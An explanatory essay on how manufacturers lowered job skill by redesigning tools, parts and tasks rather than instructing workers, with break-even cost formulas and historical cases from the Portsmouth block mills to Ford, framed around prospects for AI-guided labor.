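# Deskilling by redesigning work instead of instructing workers

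## Two ways to get skilled work from untrained people

Economists and historians of industry mostly use "deskilling" to mean lowering the skill that a job requires. Manufacturers have pursued it for more than two centuries because people with little training are easier to find and cheaper to hire than craftsmen. They have done it mainly by redesigning the task, tools, parts or product so that the work needs less skill. The alternative is instruction, which leaves the task and tools unchanged and tries to teach workers the skill the job requires by telling or showing them what to do. Most workplaces use both methods, since someone has to show a newcomer how to load even a simple machine, but the two differ in cost and in the kinds of error they prevent.

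### One plate, drilled three ways

Suppose a steel plate needs six holes in a fixed pattern so that it can bolt onto another machine part. A drill press cuts the holes easily, but positioning them to line up with the bolts is difficult.

A machinist without special tools starts with layout, which Wisc-Online's *Description of Layout Work* defines as planning the work on the surface of the material. The machinist coats the steel plate with blue dye, scribes lines into the dye with a height gauge, and punches a small dimple wherever two lines cross. The dimple holds the tip of the drill bit, which otherwise tends to "walk" sideways across the surface before the cutting edges bite. Donner's *Punches* calls making an accurate mark of sufficient depth an essential skill for a layout technician, and anyone who strikes off centre or too lightly has to repeat the procedure. For holes located this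 way, Engineers Edge's *Machinist Drilled Hole Tolerance Capabilities Chart per. AND10387* recommends a position tolerance (the variation the designer permits) of at least 2 mm in normal work and 0.5 mm in tight work. This method relies almost entirely on the machinist's skill, because the accuracy of the plate depends on how carefully the layout was done.

Suppose a novice gets the same plate, the same drill press and a sheet of instructions. Jennings, in *Drilling*, a chapter of a college machining textbook, breaks the job into 22 steps, from laying out the holes to examining the finished ones. Some steps are easy to put into words, such as putting a drop of oil on a punch mark or working out a spindle speed from a formula. Others depend on feel, which the instructions don't convey. At one point the operator lowers the spotting tool with the right hand while the left hand guides the unclamped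 vise into line beneath it. Later the operator pushes lightly, adds force until a curling chip forms, and eases off as the drill starts to break through the far side. The novice has to learn how much to ease off by trial and error, breaking some drills and perhaps ruining some plates. The instructions and the person who wrote them now supply part of the skill, but the novice still has to carry out every operation the machinist did, and can get any of them wrong.

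A drill jig changes the job itself. The jig is a metal frame or box with hardened steel sleeves, called bushings, set where the holes must go. The novice pushes the plate against fixed stops, closes a clamp and runs the drill down through each bushing. The novice doesn't mark or punch anything, and the bushing keeps the drill from wandering. Engineers Edge's recommended tolerance falls to 0.635 mm in normal work and 0.2 mm in tight work, so the guided drill holds position two and a half to three times as closely as a machinist's marking and punching allows. The jig doesn't control speed or pressure, so a careless novice can still break a drill, but the holes land in the same place on every plate. In *Jig and Fixture Design*, a manual for tool designers, Jones (1920) wrote that such devices allow "practically unskilled labor" to match and sometimes beat expert machinists, provided that the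 devices are "properly designed and correctly made".

That proviso means the skilled work moved to the toolmaker, who had to locate six bushings more exactly than any of the plates would need. The shop manual excerpted in Chest of Books' *Drill Jigs* ranks making drill jigs with the most accurate work a toolmaker does. The US Department of Energy's *Career Map* for machinists and toolmakers describes on-the-job training of a year or longer, or apprenticeships of several years, for work that can demand accuracy to a ten-thousandth of an inch. The toolmaker does the hard layout once, and the jig reproduces it on each plate. Toolmaking is therefore a residual skilled role, a skilled job that simplified production still needs, as are machine set-up and repair.

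Moving the skill into the tool also costs money before the shop makes the first plate. Jones advised designers to compare the present cost of an operation, its expected cost with the new tool, and the cost of the tool itself. He warned that shops that skip this comparison fill up with clever devices that lose money. An expensive jig makes no sense for a part that a shop will make only a few times. Redesign becomes cheaper than the alternative only above a certain number of units, called the break-even volume. A tool also has a lead time, which runs from the order to the day it works in production, while an instruction sheet has almost none.

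The woodworker and writer David Pye called the machinist's kind of work the "workmanship of risk" and the jig's kind the "workmanship of certainty". Klein explains in *The Risk is to the Object Itself* that in the first, a lapse of skill or attention can spoil the piece at any moment, while in the second, jigs, fences and stops fix the quality of the result beforehand. Pye contrasted writing with a pen and printing, and placed the typewriter between them because a typist can ruin a page in many ways but cannot make the N's look like U's. A novice using a drill jig is in a similar position to the typist. Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job* reports Pye's point that pure risk is rare even in old crafts, because craftsmen have used templates and jigs since ancient times.

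A jig does not by itself make a job unskilled. *The Jig, the Nudge, and Local Ecology*, a book chapter by Matthew Crawford (Macmillan), describes a carpenter who needs six boards of equal length and tacks down a strip of scrap plywood to guide the saw. The carpenter sees the need for the guide, makes it and throws it away afterwards, whereas a worker on an assembly line has no say in the guides, which somebody else has set. Crawford quotes an early twentieth-century saying that "Cheap men need expensive jigs", while expensive men need only their own tools.

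### The basic terms

A jig generally holds the work and guides the tool, while a fixture only holds the work in position as the tool cuts. By that rule, the "drill fixture" with bushings in the Engineers Edge chart is a jig. Shops have never been strict about the distinction, and Jones conceded that it is often hard to draw. Dies and molds give the material its shape. A die cuts or forms metal in a press, and a mold shapes molten metal or plastic. A gauge checks whether a part is within its permitted limits, so that an inspector need not judge the fit by hand. Tooling means all the jigs, fixtures, dies, molds and gauges made for one product.

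Much of this equipment exists to make parts interchangeable. In *Principles of Interchangeable Manufacturing*, Buckingham (1921) defines the practice as machining parts within limits that let workers assemble them "without fitting or further machining". Fitting was the skilled work of filing and trying each part until it matched its neighbour. Interchangeability removes this work from assembly by requiring more of the toolmaker and of the designer, who has to decide how much every surface may vary. Buckingham thought it "gross extravagance" to insist on a high degree of interchangeability for a handful of special machines.

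Task decomposition splits a job into short operations, each done by a different worker. The standard example is Adam Smith's pin factory, where one person drew the wire, another cut it and another pointed it. Taylor and Ford later built systems of management and production on the same idea.

Error-proofing, or poka-yoke, uses the shape of a part or an added device to block an error or signal it at once. Shigeo Shingo formalized the method as part of Toyota's production system, but Jones was already telling designers in 1920 to make jigs "fool-proof" because cheap help put pieces in upside down and spoiled hours of earlier machining. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a guide for hospitals, borrows the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between a slip, which is a right intention badly carried out, and a mistake, which is a wrong intention. Error-proofing works better on slips, because the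 designer must know the correct action in advance to block the others. Instruction seems to work better on mistakes. It can correct a novice who has the wrong idea of the job, but a novice who knows where the hole belongs may still drill beside it.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the examples of riding a bicycle and recognizing a face. Judging the pressure on a drill as it breaks through is another. Pye used the same distinction to separate design from workmanship. *David Pye's workmanship book*, a post on a woodworking forum, quotes him defining design as what words and drawings can convey for practical purposes, and workmanship as what they cannot. Whether people could write tacit knowledge down with enough effort is an open question, which Piore does not settle in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work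 Debate*.

"Deskilling" can mean either a person's loss of skill through disuse or a reduction in the skill a job requires. Writers on automation often use it in the first sense, for example to describe a pilot who flies mostly on autopilot and gets worse at flying by hand. Jigs, divided tasks and snap-together products deskill jobs in the second sense, whatever happens afterwards to the people who hold them. The drill jig, for example, lowers the skill a job requires, even though the novice who uses it had no skill to lose.

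Whether a job has lost skill depends on how skill is measured. Piore, an economist at MIT, watched factories install new equipment over several decades. The engineers who designed a machine, or the vendors who sold it, were in effect its first operators, and they gradually handed it over to workers with less schooling. The job had lost skill if skill means formal training. But a job that needs less formal training can still depend on what workers learn by doing it. These workers came to understand the machine in their own way, could not easily explain what they were doing, and often altered the equipment to make it easier to run.

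### Five levers of redesign

Designers and managers have five main ways to lower the skill that a job needs:

1. Divide the task: in the pin factory, each worker learns one operation instead of a trade.
2. Hold and guide the part: a drill jig puts the holes in the right place whoever runs the drill.
3. Block errors: a 3.5-inch diskette fits into its drive only the right way round, so users need no training.
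4. Change the product: IBM replaced the usual screws and belts of a desktop printer with parts that snap together.
5. Automate the hardest step: a computer-controlled machine moves the drill to each position, and the operator loads the plate.

The two approaches work together. Piore recalls Marx's argument that nobody could have imagined a machine to do a pin maker's whole job, but once cutting wire is a separate task, a machine to do it is easy to imagine. Designing a product for machines to assemble can also make it easier for people to assemble. George's *Proprinter Design for Manufacturability* (1993) treats IBM's printer as a case of design for automated assembly lines. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular design for assembly 1980s style* (2021) describes a film in which an engineer puts the printer together by hand in a few minutes, without tools. Most parts dropped straight down into place,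 and clips molded into the plastic held them.

Some of the work had only moved elsewhere. A reader of the Hackaday article objected that many of the "parts" in the film were assemblies that somebody had built earlier, and another, who claimed to have designed the screw that drives the print head, confirmed that IBM bought various sub-assemblies from suppliers. Other readers complained that the clips grew brittle and made repairs miserable. Timing only the final assembly leaves out both the earlier assembly and the later repairs, and the same caution applies to most claims that anyone can do a job.

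### Why cheap instruction may not be enough

An AI that follows a job through a camera could guide a novice at every step for almost nothing per hour, and answer questions that no printed sheet anticipates. Physical work that people do under such real-time guidance is AI-directed labor. Forecasts about it depend heavily on how factories of the past got good work out of novices. If they did it mainly by teaching them well, AI could repeat that success quickly and in many places. If they did it with jigs, divided tasks and altered products, cheap instruction may not repeat it, because somebody would still have to design the changes, pay for them and wait for the tools.

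Live guidance slightly blurs the line between instructing workers and redesigning their work. Norman distinguished knowledge in the head, which people must remember, from knowledge in the world, which the workplace supplies. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* offers a rough test, which is that knowledge in the world can be photographed in use. Work instructions are a gray area. They probably count as knowledge in the world if workers can see and understand them at the point of use, but otherwise workers have to remember them. An AI's spoken or projected directions would pass that test better than a training course does, and novices would not have to memorize them. Novices would still have to do the manual work themselves, however, and whether spoken guidance can make up for their lack of manual feel is an empirical question.

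No single kind of available evidence settles the matter. Cost models give the break-even volume of a jig or a mold, but only for assumed wages and prices, and they are built on the assumption that novices can do the simplified work. Factory statistics cover many firms over long periods and can show whether machinery was associated with less skilled labor. However, they seldom separate the effect of the machines from that of dividing the work, and a census category such as "laborer" is a poor guide to what a person knew. Wartime records are the closest thing to a mass trial with beginners, but equipment, training, experience and order volumes all grew at once, with governments paying. Tooling schedules show how long firms waited for their tools, but not how much skill the tools replaced.

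Experiments can isolate the effect of a single device by comparing people who have it with people who do not, but they usually involve short tasks and last hours instead of months. Systems in daily commercial use show that an arrangement can last, but the companies that run them choose which figures to publish and rarely keep a comparison group. Furniture kits and home-built aircraft show that untrained people can finish a well-prepared job, but the kits that people abandon halfway are harder to count. Workplace studies like Piore's record unwritten know-how that is missing from statistics, but they cover only a few sites and do not estimate how large the effect is elsewhere.

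## Cost models: how many units it takes for redesign to pay

### Why small markets keep workers versatile

The idea that redesign needs volume goes back at least to Adam Smith's chapter "That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market" in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith argued that people specialize only as far as they can sell what they make beyond their own needs. A full-time nail maker could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year, but buyers in the remote Scottish Highlands would not take even one day's output in a year. In Smith's account, low demand for any one product led the country smith to do every kind of ironwork and the country carpenter to also make furniture, wheels, ploughs and carts.

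In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage describes a case in which a bigger order changed the method of work. The British Navy Board asked the engineer Henry Maudslay for iron water tanks. Each tank needed 1,680 rivet holes, and punching them with hand presses cost seven shillings. Maudslay was reluctant, but he made one tank as a trial and then offered to supply eighty a week if the Board would order 2,000. The Board agreed, and he built special tools that cut the cost of punching to ninepence a tank. The price of a tank fell from £17 to £15.

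The saving on punching was six shillings and threepence a tank, or £625 over 2,000 tanks. Maudslay could have spent anything less than that on punching tools and still saved money, even if he scrapped them afterwards. On an order of forty tanks, the limit would have been £12 10s. Babbage does not give the cost of the tools or say who worked them, so the case is evidence about how volume affects the return on tools, but not about skill.

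### Buying only the skill each step needs

Smith gave three reasons why dividing a job makes goods cheaper: workers become more dexterous, they waste less time changing tasks, and they or others invent machines for the separate steps. Babbage thought this list left out the most important reason. A craftsman who does a whole job must have enough skill for its hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill during the easy steps too. An employer who divides the job can buy "exactly that precise quantity" of skill and strength each step needs.

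Suppose a cabinet takes ten hours to make. One hour is fitting, which only a craftsman paid $40 an hour can do, and the other nine are sanding and packing, which a novice paid $15 an hour can do. A craftsman working alone costs $400 per cabinet. Although nobody works any faster, dividing the work lowers the cost to $175, with $40 going to the craftsman and $135 to novices.

The saving depends on keeping the craftsman busy with fitting. A shop that sells one cabinet a day but must pay the craftsman for ten hours spends $535 on the divided job and would do better not to divide it. Babbage similarly concluded that once a manufacturer has found the best number of workers for a process, any factory whose workforce is not a multiple of that number will produce at a higher cost.

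Babbage's main example was pin-making, for which he had the wages and time for each step. Ten people spent a combined total of a little over seven and a half hours on a pound of pins, and their labor cost just under 13 pence. Daily earnings ranged from fourpence halfpenny for the boy who coiled wire for the heads to six shillings for the man who whitened the finished pins. The three best-paid operations took about a seventeenth of the total time. If the man who whitened the pins had done every step at the same speed, the labor would have cost 46 pence. Babbage said this was 3.75 times as much, though his own totals give about 3.6.

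Two things complicate the result. Babbage inferred skill from wages, but employers of the time probably paid women and children less for other reasons too, so some of the saving did not come from using less skilled labor. The longest step, fixing the heads, had also already been redesigned. The women and children who did it dropped a weighted die onto each pin, and the hollow in the die shaped the head. The die needed repair after about thirty pounds of pins.

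### The break-even volume

Let F be the one-off cost of the redesign, c_s the cost of a unit made by skilled workers, and c_n the cost of a unit made by novices after the redesign. An order of N units costs N × c_s the old way and F + N × c_n the new way. The two totals are equal at

N* = F / (c_s − c_n)

and redesign is cheaper for any larger order. If F is $120,000 and the cost of a unit falls from $50 to $20, each unit pays back $30 and N* is 4,000.

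Suppose half of F is engineering time and AI makes that time free. F drops to $60,000 and N* to 2,000. Redesign now pays for a firm that expects to sell 3,000 units, but still not for one that expects to sell 300. N* is proportional to F, so getting it down to 40 units would mean cutting the original F by 99%, to $1,200, which would have to cover steel, machining and trials as well as design.

Toolrooms use fuller versions of the formula. In *Economics and Management Aspects Dies and Jigs Production*, a paper for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, Fairbanks (1968) considered a $400 tool that saves three cents of labor on each piece, or four and a half cents with overhead. Dividing $400 by the larger saving gives a break-even volume of about 8,900 pieces. Fairbanks also included interest, taxes, repairs and a $10 set-up, which raised the break-even volume to about 10,900.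 If the same pieces were made in ten separate runs, each with its own set-up, it would be about 12,900.

Even when a tool would pay for itself, someone has to put up the money first. Fairbanks, who advised developing countries, had seen new equipment stand idle for years because it lacked dies and tooling. In one case, backers had approved a project costing several hundred thousand dollars, but then nobody could raise $10,000 for the tools.

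### The same threshold in time

A buyer in a hurry cares about a different threshold. Let L be the delay before the tools work, r_s the weekly output of the skilled workers and r_n the weekly output of the novices once they have the tools. The skilled shop finishes N units in N / r_s weeks, and the redesigned one in L + N / r_n weeks. Redesign finishes first when

N > L / (1/r_s − 1/r_n)

With a 20-week delay and outputs of 10 and 100 units a week, the threshold is about 222 units, which either shop would complete in just over 22 weeks.

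With the costs used earlier, an order of 1,000 units is far too small to pay for the tools, but with them the order takes 30 weeks instead of 100. A private firm would usually keep its craftsmen on such an order, while a government at war might pay the extra cost to get the units sooner.

The threshold depends heavily on how many craftsmen are available. If the skilled shop can hire enough of them to make 50 units a week, the threshold rises from 222 units to 2,000. The speed argument for redesign is therefore strongest where craftsmen are scarce. A firm can also use both methods for one order, with craftsmen starting production while the toolmakers work.

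### When there are no skilled workers to hire

In some places and emergencies, no craftsmen are available at an affordable wage, so the alternative to redesign is to have novices follow instructions with ordinary tools. If each attempt costs c and a fraction d of attempts fail, each good unit costs c / (1 − d) on average. This cost replaces c_s in the formula. The table keeps F at $120,000 and c_n at $20, and sets c at $30.

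| Share of units that instructed novices spoil | Cost per good unit | Break-even volume for redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 | 12,000 |
| 10% | $33 | 9,000 |
| 40% | $50 | 4,000 |
| 70% | $100 | 1,500 |
| 90% | $300 | about 430 |

Better instruction makes redesign harder to justify. If guidance from an AI cut the share of spoiled units from 40% to 10%, the break-even volume would rise from 4,000 to 9,000 units. If the AI also halved F, the break-even volume would fall to 4,500. Cheap AI could make both redesign and instruction cheaper, and we can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect is larger.

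Small risks of error add up over a long job. The textbook drilling job described earlier has 22 steps. If a novice has a 2% chance of ruining the plate at each step, about 36% of the plates end up as scrap. If the chance is 0.5%, about 10% do. An instructor who catches most errors just before they happen could therefore greatly reduce scrap, provided that they are errors words can prevent.

The expression c / (1 − d) understates the cost of instruction if the firm has to pay for inspection or misses some bad units, since a bad unit that reaches a customer can cost far more than c. It overstates the cost if some bad units can be repaired.

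c is not constant either, because people speed up with practice. *A general cost model to assess the implementation of collaborative robots* (Barravecchia, Mastrogiacomo and Franceschini, 2023) uses a standard learning curve in which each doubling of output multiplies the time per unit by a fixed percentage. At 90%, the second unit takes 90% as long as the first, the fourth 81% and the eighth 73%. Workers settle at a standard time in long runs but never reach it in small lots, so an estimate based on standard times understates the cost of a short order.

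### What the simple formula leaves out

A design change can make the existing tools useless, so the number of units made between revisions, not total sales, has to exceed the threshold. Suppose a product will sell 10,000 units, well above the 4,000 needed in the example, but its maker revises it every 2,500 units and has to buy new tools each time. Four sets of tools and 10,000 units at the lower unit cost come to $680,000, compared with $500,000 using skilled workers.

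The firm must also commit to a redesign before it knows how many units it will sell. *Economics of Tooling for Interchangeable Production* (1924), a paper for automotive engineers, advised giving the people who plan the tools both the daily output and the total quantity, but a custom shop can seldom supply the total.

Sharing tools across products lowers the number of units each needs to break even. If $90,000 of the $120,000 buys a base fixture that fits four products, and each product needs $30,000 of its own attachments, each product's share of the cost is $52,500, which it recovers at 1,750 units. This is one way for a firm with many low-volume products to afford redesign, though the designers have to make the products similar enough to fit the shared base.

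Dividing work also requires coordination. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, Becker and Murphy (1994) disagreed with Smith's claim that market size is the main limit on specialization. In their model, producing a good requires a continuous range of essential tasks, which a team of n people divides equally. Output per person, B, rises with n because each member has fewer tasks to master. The cost of coordination per person, C, also rises, because members of larger teams have more reason to shirk, more chances to hold up the others for a bigger share, and more opportunities to misunderstand each other. The best team size is where one more member adds as much to C as to B.

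Suppose that for a team of n members, B is 100 × √n and C, the cost of coordination, is 10 × n. The best team then has 25 members, however many customers there are. If the cost of coordination halves to 5 × n, the best team has 100 members. Smith's limit applies only when the market is too small to support a team of the best size. In Becker and Murphy's example, most pediatricians in a city treat childhood illness in general, although the city has enough sick children to support narrower specialists. Parents often do not know what is wrong with a child, so they would have to visit several doctors if each treated only one disease.

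Coordination costs add to c_n in the break-even formula. An extra $10 a unit for supervision, handling and mix-ups would raise N* from 4,000 to 6,000, and with an extra $30 the redesign would never pay. Becker and Murphy claim that coordination is usually the tighter limit, but they support this with examples rather than measured costs. Their argument is therefore plausible for modern economies in general but does not show what limited any particular factory.

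*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, a broad job commands a higher wage because the worker must learn every skill in it, while dividing the job adds hand-offs between workers. When AI takes over some steps, broad jobs need less skill and become cheaper, which favors keeping them whole. But AI may also make hand-offs cheaper, which favors dividing jobs. The model does not predict which effect is larger. It covers AI that carries out steps itself, not AI that tells a person how to carry them out.

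### Published thresholds

In cost estimates for real or typical products, the number of units a redesign needs to pay for itself ranges over four orders of magnitude. Boothroyd, an engineer who developed methods for designing products that are easy to assemble, compared two versions of a base in *Design for Assembly* (1987). One was made of machined parts held together by 36 fasteners, and the other was a single casting that did the same job. The bolted version cost $128.33. The casting cost $51.87, including $3 for tooling, which cost $3,000 and was spread over 1,000 units. Before tooling, each casting saved about $79, so the tooling would pay for itself after 38 units if the foundry charged the same price for so small a batch. Most of the saving came from material and machining, since assembling the bolted version took just six minutes.

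Machines that assemble parts automatically need far more volume. Boothroyd Dewhurst's *An automatic assembly analysis*, a tutorial for the cost-estimating software that Boothroyd's company sells, covers a small assembly of eight parts. A manual line at $30 an hour is cheapest up to nearly 855,000 units over the product's life. Above that, a machine costing about $219,000 is cheaper. The main obstacle is a round plate with two screw holes. A feeder cannot locate the holes from the plate's outline, so people at five stations have to place it by hand. Cropping the plate's edges to match the holes lets a machine place it, which lowers the threshold to 410,000 units.

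| Example | Up-front purchase | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boothroyd, bolted base replaced by a casting | $3,000 of casting tooling | about 38 |
| Fairbanks, die or jig | $400 tool | about 10,900 |
| Boothroyd Dewhurst, eight parts with the redesigned plate | automatic assembly machine | 410,000 |
| Boothroyd Dewhurst, eight parts with the original plate | $219,000 assembly machine | about 855,000 |

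A redesign can pay at low volume if it removes a great deal of cost from each unit. Fairbanks's tool is the cheapest of the four purchases, but it saves pennies per piece, while the casting saves most of the cost of a product. The size of the purchase therefore does not determine the order of the rows.

The two Boothroyd examples compare designs, or people with machines, rather than craftsmen with novices, so they do not measure c_s − c_n directly. They are also estimates made with the company's own methods, not factory accounts. Still, they help separate two of the levers of redesign. In another example in the 1987 paper, reducing a sheet-metal assembly from 24 parts to two cut its manual assembly cost by 92%. Automating the original design would have saved 86%, at an assumed 2.4 million units a year. Once people could snap the product together, automating its assembly would have saved almost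 nothing more. Boothroyd found that the cost of manual assembly hardly changes with volume, so a simpler product can help a small producer who could never justify an assembly machine.

But he also warned that changing a product already in production just to make assembly cheaper is almost certainly not worthwhile, because the maker has already bought one set of tooling and would have to buy another.

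Practitioners use cruder rules. In the trade magazine Assembly, an industry source named Rice says one part a minute is in the range of manual work and 60 a minute is in the range of automation, because loading a part by hand takes five or six seconds. Over a 2,000-hour working year, those rates come to 120,000 and 7.2 million parts.

### Trades that stayed skilled

If volume matters this much, skilled work should have survived wherever orders were small, even while Ford was building cars on a moving line. The historian Philip Scranton found a great deal of such work. *Philip Scranton, Endless Novelty* (Thomson 1999), a review of his book, reports an estimate that firms working to custom order or in small batches produced roughly half of the value added by American manufacturing between 1890 and 1923. Scranton's earlier article, *Diversity in Diversity* (1991), put the share at a little under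 half in 1909 and called the estimate crude because census categories mixed different kinds of production. Value added also doesn't measure the number of workers or skilled jobs.

Some of these trades, such as locomotive building, could not spread the cost of tooling over long runs. Samuel Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said this was because demand fluctuated sharply, the firm could not build ahead of orders, mass production was impracticable, and the work needed specialists. Scranton describes workers in such shops as moderately versatile, each competent in a class of work or tools, so not all of them were masters of a whole trade.

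Hourly wages understate what it cost to keep skilled workers. When General Electric's sales fell by 75% after 1893, the company laid off nearly two-thirds of its workforce but kept a core of 3,000, even though it didn't have enough work to occupy them full time. In the formula, c_s should include some of the cost of that idle time.

The same company also used different methods for different volumes. It designed turbines to order, made parts in batches and mass-produced light bulbs. This fits the break-even model better than the national totals do, because one management used all three methods at the same time.

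The supply of skilled labor mattered as well as volume. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Workshop of the World* describes a city of small and mid-sized family firms that relied on highly skilled workers, and attributes its specialty production partly to the abundance of such workers. Cheap or plentiful craftsmen lower the unit cost of skilled work, c_s, and so raise the break-even volume, N*. An order large enough to justify new tooling in a town short of machinists might have been too small to justify it in Philadelphia.

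## Factory records from 1800 to 1930: how far machines and divided work replaced skill

### The Portsmouth block mills

Sailing warships ran their ropes through pulley blocks, each made of a wooden shell, a grooved wheel and a pin. Nelson's *Victory* needed more than a thousand of them, and the Royal Navy bought about 100,000 a year during the Napoleonic Wars, according to the Science Museum's *Ship's rigging pulley block shaping machine, 1700-1799*. For the dockyard at Portsmouth, the engineer Marc Isambard Brunel designed a set of machines that each did one job in a fixed sequence. Linda Hall Library's *Henry Maudslay* gives the usual estimate that ten unskilled operators replaced about a hundred skilled workers. That count leaves out Maudslay's workshop, which built the machines, and whoever kept them in repair.

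The change took five years. Brunel won approval in August 1802 and installed the first machines the following January, but Grace's Guide describes repeated changes to the layout and plant before the mills could supply the whole Navy in September 1807. An old encyclopedia entry, Chest of Books' *Block Machinery*, puts the total cost at £53,000, including the steam engine, buildings and interest, and says the savings repaid it in four years. At the entry's figure of 140,000 blocks a year, that implies the mills saved slightly under two shillings a block and had to make about 560,000 blocks to break even. Few customers other than a navy at war could have ordered that many. The saving is open to dispute, partly because Brunel's reward depended on it. *Performance-based pay*, a study of Brunel's correspondence with the naval authorities, offers alternative interpretations of the figure.

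### Interchangeable muskets

Guns were harder to make this way because their metal parts have to fit together closely. At the start of the nineteenth century, workers filed musket parts by hand until they fitted, according to Invention & Technology's *Robbins & Lawrence And The American System* (1991). Simeon North, a Connecticut gunmaker, won the first contract for guns with interchangeable parts in 1813. Robert Woodbury showed in 1960 that the parts of Eli Whitney's guns were not interchangeable, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who invented interchangeable parts?* (2011), although popular histories credit Whitney with the method. The historian Merritt Roe Smith later identified the US Ordnance Department as the main force behind it.

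Digital History dates the first success to 1823, when John Hall used water-powered machines to make rifles with interchangeable parts at the Harpers Ferry armory. The Springfield Armory did not begin making an interchangeable model of the army's standard musket in quantity until 1844, 31 years after North's contract. In 1854 a visiting British committee took apart ten Springfield muskets, each made in a different year, mixed up the parts and handed them to an assembler, who put the guns together with only a screwdriver.

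In *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984), the historian David Hounshell argues that these muskets almost certainly cost more than muskets made the old way. The army paid because it wanted guns that were easy to repair. Private firms were slower to follow. Hounshell found that Singer was making about half a million sewing machines a year around 1880 while still employing men to file the parts to fit. To eliminate fitting, a firm needed both high volume and a way to make accurate parts for less than the fitters' wages, which took decades of work on machines and gauges.

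### Taylor: the stopwatch and the slide rule

The engineer Frederick Taylor is famous for telling workers exactly what to do, but this worked very differently in two cases he describes in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911).

At Bethlehem Steel in 1899, laborers carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank and dropped them into railway cars, averaging 12.5 tons a day each. Taylor calculated that a suitable man could load 47 or 48 tons if he rested at the right moments. His assistants watched a gang of about 75 men, picked four, and started with a man Taylor called Schmidt. A supervisor with a watch stood over Schmidt and told him when to lift, walk and sit down. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons on the first day and kept up that pace afterwards, for 60% more pay.

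Nobody changed the iron, the plank or the car, so this was instruction rather than redesign. It resembles AI-directed labor, with a supervisor in place of the AI. But the job needed strength and stamina rather than a craft, so instruction had little skill to replace. Taylor also reported that only about one man in eight in the gang could work at the new pace, so much of the gain came from selecting those men and paying them more. The story may also be unreliable. Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared it with other records in a 1974 article and concluded that Taylor had made up much of it.

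Metal cutting required skill because a machinist at a lathe had to choose how fast to turn the work, how deep to cut and how quickly to advance the tool. Taylor identified twelve variables that affected the best choice. Over 26 years, starting in 1880, he and his colleagues recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, cut more than 800,000 pounds of metal into chips and spent an estimated $150,000 to $200,000. Carl Barth, a mathematician on the team, turned the results into slide rules for finding the best settings in less than half a minute. Planners then wrote the settings on instruction cards, and the machinist followed them.

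A clerk could now look up part of what had once required a machinist's judgment. In *Shop Management* (1903), Taylor looked forward to running almost all of a shop's machines with cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments". The case also shows that good instruction can have a large fixed cost, as a jig does, although the same slide rules could serve many products.

Taylor described one demonstration in which the new method ran a lathe between two and a half and nine times as fast as before. His team had worked out the settings with slide rules, but it had also changed the pulleys that drove the lathe and reground the cutting tools to standard shapes. The result therefore combines the effects of instruction and redesign, and Taylor gave no separate figure for either. The cards covered only decisions that could be expressed as numbers, not skills such as clamping an awkward casting so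 that it would not shift.

### Ford: accurate parts first, then the moving line

Hounshell contrasts Taylor, who mostly took the machinery as given and tried to change how men worked, with Ford's engineers, who built machines and then found people to tend them. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) describes how quickly Ford's workforce changed. In 1908 Ford had 450 employees, who assembled cars from parts made by outside machine shops. The parts were not very accurate, so assembly involved a good deal of shaping and fitting. In 1910 about two-thirds of the workforce were foremen or mechanics Ford rated as skilled or highly skilled.

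Ford had by then decided to build only the Model T. The company began making parts accurately enough that they needed no skilled fitting, and increasingly cut them on single-purpose machines. By 1913 about 14,000 workers were making 248,307 cars a year, and by 1914 more than half the workforce were recent immigrants from unindustrialized parts of southern and eastern Europe.

The moving assembly line came too late to explain most of this. Ford installed its first one in April 1913 and tried one for the chassis that October, but Raff and Summers stress that most production workers were still not on a line at the end of the year. Special tools also made up only about a tenth of the total, according to Henry Ford's *My Life and Work* (1922), which he wrote with a ghostwriter. The rest were ordinary machines that the company had adjusted to one job.

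According to the book, men in the foundry did everything by hand in 1910, but machines later made the molds. About 5% of the workers were then fully skilled molders and core setters, and the other 95% each did one operation that they could learn within two days. At the hardening furnaces, experts had judged the heat of the steel by experience until Ford replaced their judgment with a pyrometer, an instrument that measures high temperatures. The man at the furnace then followed colored lights. The lights were a form of live instruction, but they worked because the pyrometer had taken over the hard part of the job, which was judging the heat.

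Other gains needed hardly any machinery. A foreman with a stopwatch found that men putting piston rods into pistons spent four hours of a nine-hour day walking. He split the job into three, put a slide on the bench and added an inspector. According to the book, 28 men had made 175 assemblies a day and seven men now made 2,600, which would be a gain of about sixtyfold per worker. But the book also says that each assembly used to take just over three minutes, which is possible only if each man made 175 a day. On that reading, the labor per assembly fell to about 78 seconds, and output per hour of labor rose about 2.4 times.

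The first moving line made magnetos, which supplied the engine's spark. The book says one man working alone took about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto, though its figure of 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day works out to 14 or 15 minutes each. Dividing the job into 29 operations along a line cut the time to 13 minutes 10 seconds. Raising the line eight inches cut it to seven minutes, and adjusting the line's speed cut it to five. For the chassis, the best average at a fixed spot was 12 hours 28 minutes of labor. Pulling the chassis past piles of parts with a rope and windlass cut this to 5 hours 50 minutes. By early 1914, after Ford had raised the line to waist height and divided the work further, a chassis took 1 hour 33 minutes. These figures measure labor time rather than skill, and they start after Ford had removed most of the fitting.

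Ford made so many cars that even tiny savings on each one were worthwhile. It adopted a change almost automatically if the change would pay for itself within about three months. At the peak rate of around 4,000 cars a day, three months' output was about 300,000 cars, so a $3,000 device had to save only one cent per car.

### How long Ford's jobs took to learn

*My Life and Work* includes a table of the time needed to become proficient in the company's jobs:

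| Training time | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 43% |
| One day to one week | 36% |
| One to two weeks | 6% |
| One month to one year | 14% |
| One to six years | 1% |

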